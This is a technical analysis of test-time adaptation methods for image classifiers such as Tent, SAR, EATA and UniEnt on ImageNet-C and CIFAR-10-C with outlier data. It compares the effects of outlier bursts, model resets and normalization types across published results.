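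Bursts seem to make detection harder. At a 75% outlier share, AUROC is lower in bursts for every method except SoTTA, by 4.7 points for Tent and 3.0 for UniEnt. Batch normalization may explain this. In the earlier example, known-class samples have mean 0 in a channel and outliers have mean 2. Normalizing a mixed batch with 75% outliers leaves the two means about 1.5 apart. When the groups arrive in separate batches, normalization subtracts each group's own mean, which moves both means to 0 and removes the difference between them.

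The results don't fully support this explanation. At a 50% share, bursts lower Tent's AUROC by 4.2 points but raise that of UniEnt+ by 2.1. SAR with group normalization also has a lower AUROC in bursts, although it doesn't use batch statistics.

SAR with batch normalization is the main exception on accuracy. It reaches 13.9% with one outlier batch per known-class batch, 21.4% with two and 19.2% with three. In mixed batches where half the samples are outliers, it reaches 26.3%. Nothing about the outliers explains why two batches do less harm than one, and Li and Shelhamer report no repeated runs that would show how much SAR's results vary by chance.

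The bursts are also short. Three batches contain 192 images, or about six seconds of video at 30 frames a second. A known-class batch always follows, and outliers still make up at least half the stream. The experiment therefore doesn't test a model that runs for hours without outliers and then receives only outliers for several minutes.

### Resets and long adaptation

Tent's accuracy on ImageNet-C ranges from 2.5% to 43.8% in papers that all use a standard ResNet-50 and batches of 64. The lowest figure comes from Li and Shelhamer, who never reset the model and filled half of each batch with textures as outliers. Their Tent run without outliers still reached only 9.64%, about half the source model's 18.2%, so most of the drop from 18.2% to 2.5% must have another cause.

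The highest figure comes from an earlier comparison without outliers, *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023). The same group then tested many of these methods with outliers in the STAMP paper, so comparing the two papers gives an estimate of how much a 20% outlier share lowers performance.

| Method | No outliers, 2023 | 20% Textures-C, 2024 | 20% Places365-C, 2024 |
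|---|---|---|---|
| BN Stats | 31.7 | 31.6 | 31.1 |
| Tent | 43.8 | 39.0 | 34.9 |
| SAR | 45.9 | 45.6 | 44.9 |
| EATA | 48.3 | 46.4 | 46.4 |

Neither paper states whether the model resets between corruptions, but it probably does in both. The 2023 benchmark treats each corruption as a separate task and uses the term "continual" for adaptation to changing conditions. STAMP's setup instructions, as listed by Ecosyste.ms, don't mention resets, but they describe the project as built on the 2023 benchmark's code. STAMP's step-size schedule lasts about as long as one corruption, which also suggests that the model resets between corruptions.

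If both papers did reset the model, Tent did 5 to 9 points worse with outliers, and the other three methods did at most 2 points worse. The two papers tuned their settings separately, so outliers may not be the cause of differences of a point or two. The drop from 43.8% to 9.64%, which happened without outliers, is far larger than any of these differences.

The length of the run may not fully explain that drop. In the 2023 benchmark, Yu and colleagues also let Tent adapt for ten passes over the data, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose slightly, from 43.8% to 44.9%. With resets, ten passes over one corruption take about 7,800 updates. Li and Shelhamer's continual run takes somewhat more, about 11,700 without outliers. The changes from one corruption to the next may do more harm than the number of updates.

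Li and Shelhamer don't give the learning rate they used for Tent, so a rate that was too high could also have caused some of the collapse. The 9.64% result shows that Tent can fail on ImageNet-C without outliers, but it may not be typical of a carefully tuned continual run.

Without outliers, SAR's accuracy in the same continual run was 31.67%, almost identical to the 31.66% that Yu and colleagues measured for BN Stats in 2023. BN Stats gives the same result with or without resets. SAR may have contributed almost nothing beyond new normalization statistics in this run, perhaps because its recovery rule kept restoring the source parameters. If so, distorted statistics caused most of its decline to 31.0% with near outliers and 29.8% with far ones.

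The interaction between resets and outliers is easier to see on CIFAR-10-C, because Tent doesn't collapse there in a single round. The table combines results from three papers that apparently use the same source model. The last column shows results with a 50% share of SVHN-C outliers.

| | Accuracy, no outliers | Accuracy, with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Reset before each corruption, Li and Shelhamer | 87.93 | 85.27 |
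| One continual round, Lee and colleagues | 87.44 | 72.20 |
| One continual round, Gao and colleagues | Not given here | 79.38 |

Without outliers, removing the resets lowers Tent's accuracy by only half a point. Adding outliers while keeping the resets lowers it by 2.7 points. Adding outliers and removing the resets lowers it by 8.6 to 15.7 points, much more than the two separate losses combined, probably because damage from outliers accumulates from one corruption to the next unless a reset removes it. Over fifty rounds, Tent's accuracy also collapsed without outliers, so resets become important even in outlier-free streams if the run is long enough.

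Resetting the model before each corruption gives it help that it wouldn't have in use, because a deployed model gets no signal when fog turns to snow. An operator could reset the model at fixed intervals, but each reset would discard any useful adjustment to the current weather. Frequent resets can also make outlier detection worse for UniEnt, which learns to be uncertain about the outliers it has seen.

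### Normalization layers

Of the three common types of normalization, only batch normalization uses statistics that depend on the other images in the batch. Li and Shelhamer therefore tested SAR with all three on ImageNet-C, again with ImageNet-O-C as the outliers.

| Network and normalization | Outlier share | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch | 25% | 29.63 | 41.41 | 97.29 | 17.93 |
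| ResNet-50, batch | 50% | 26.30 | 41.05 | 97.12 | 14.35 |
| ResNet-50, batch | 75% | 18.42 | 43.78 | 87.22 | 13.52 |
| ResNet-50, group | 25% | 35.26 | 51.25 | 97.72 | 22.90 |
| ResNet-50, group | 50% | 30.22 | 51.67 | 97.28 | 19.76 |
| ResNet-50, group | 75% | 28.67 | 52.86 | 96.80 | 17.94 |
| Vision transformer, layer | 25% | 54.44 | 69.25 | 85.77 | 44.15 |
| Vision transformer, layer | 50% | 53.73 | 68.51 | 86.93 | 43.60 |
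| Vision transformer, layer | 75% | 55.58 | 70.95 | 84.97 | 38.61 |

Li and Shelhamer call layer normalization the most stable when they discuss these results, but they call group normalization the most stable in their conclusion. Layer normalization is the most stable on accuracy, which varies by 1.9 points across the three shares, compared with 6.6 for group normalization and 11.2 for batch normalization. AUROC varies by less than 3 points with all three, and least with group normalization.

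The conclusion may also draw on the burst experiment, where SAR with group normalization had 31.4% accuracy and 47.6% AUROC at every burst length. Li and Shelhamer give no burst results for layer normalization. Accuracy also stayed between 31.40% and 31.44% whether the stream had no outliers, near outliers or far outliers. A model that keeps learning from the stream should vary more than that, so SAR probably barely changed the network in these runs and was stable for the same reason a frozen model would be.

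One row for the vision transformer also looks wrong. When the share rises from 50% to 75%, accuracy and AUROC both improve, but OSCR falls by five points. Dividing OSCR by accuracy gives an AUROC for correctly classified samples of about 81% at a 50% share and 69% at a 75% share. For misclassified samples, the implied AUROC is 54% at a 50% share and 73% at a 75% share. Misclassified samples would therefore be easier to tell from outliers than correctly classified ones at a 75% share. An error in one of the figures for that share is more likely than such a reversal.

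The comparison between batch and group normalization is the more useful one because both networks are ResNet-50s. Group normalization gives higher accuracy at every share of outliers and loses less between 25% and 75%, as expected if outliers can't distort its statistics. But the two networks were trained separately, and Li and Shelhamer don't report the group-normalized network's accuracy before adaptation, so part of its lead may be unrelated to outliers.

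The vision transformer differs from the batch-normalized ResNet-50 in its whole architecture, and the choice of outliers also gives it an advantage. ImageNet-O contains images selected because they had fooled a ResNet-50, so another ResNet-50 is more likely than a transformer to be confident about them. The 27-point AUROC gap between the two models at a 50% outlier share therefore can't measure the benefit of layer normalization.
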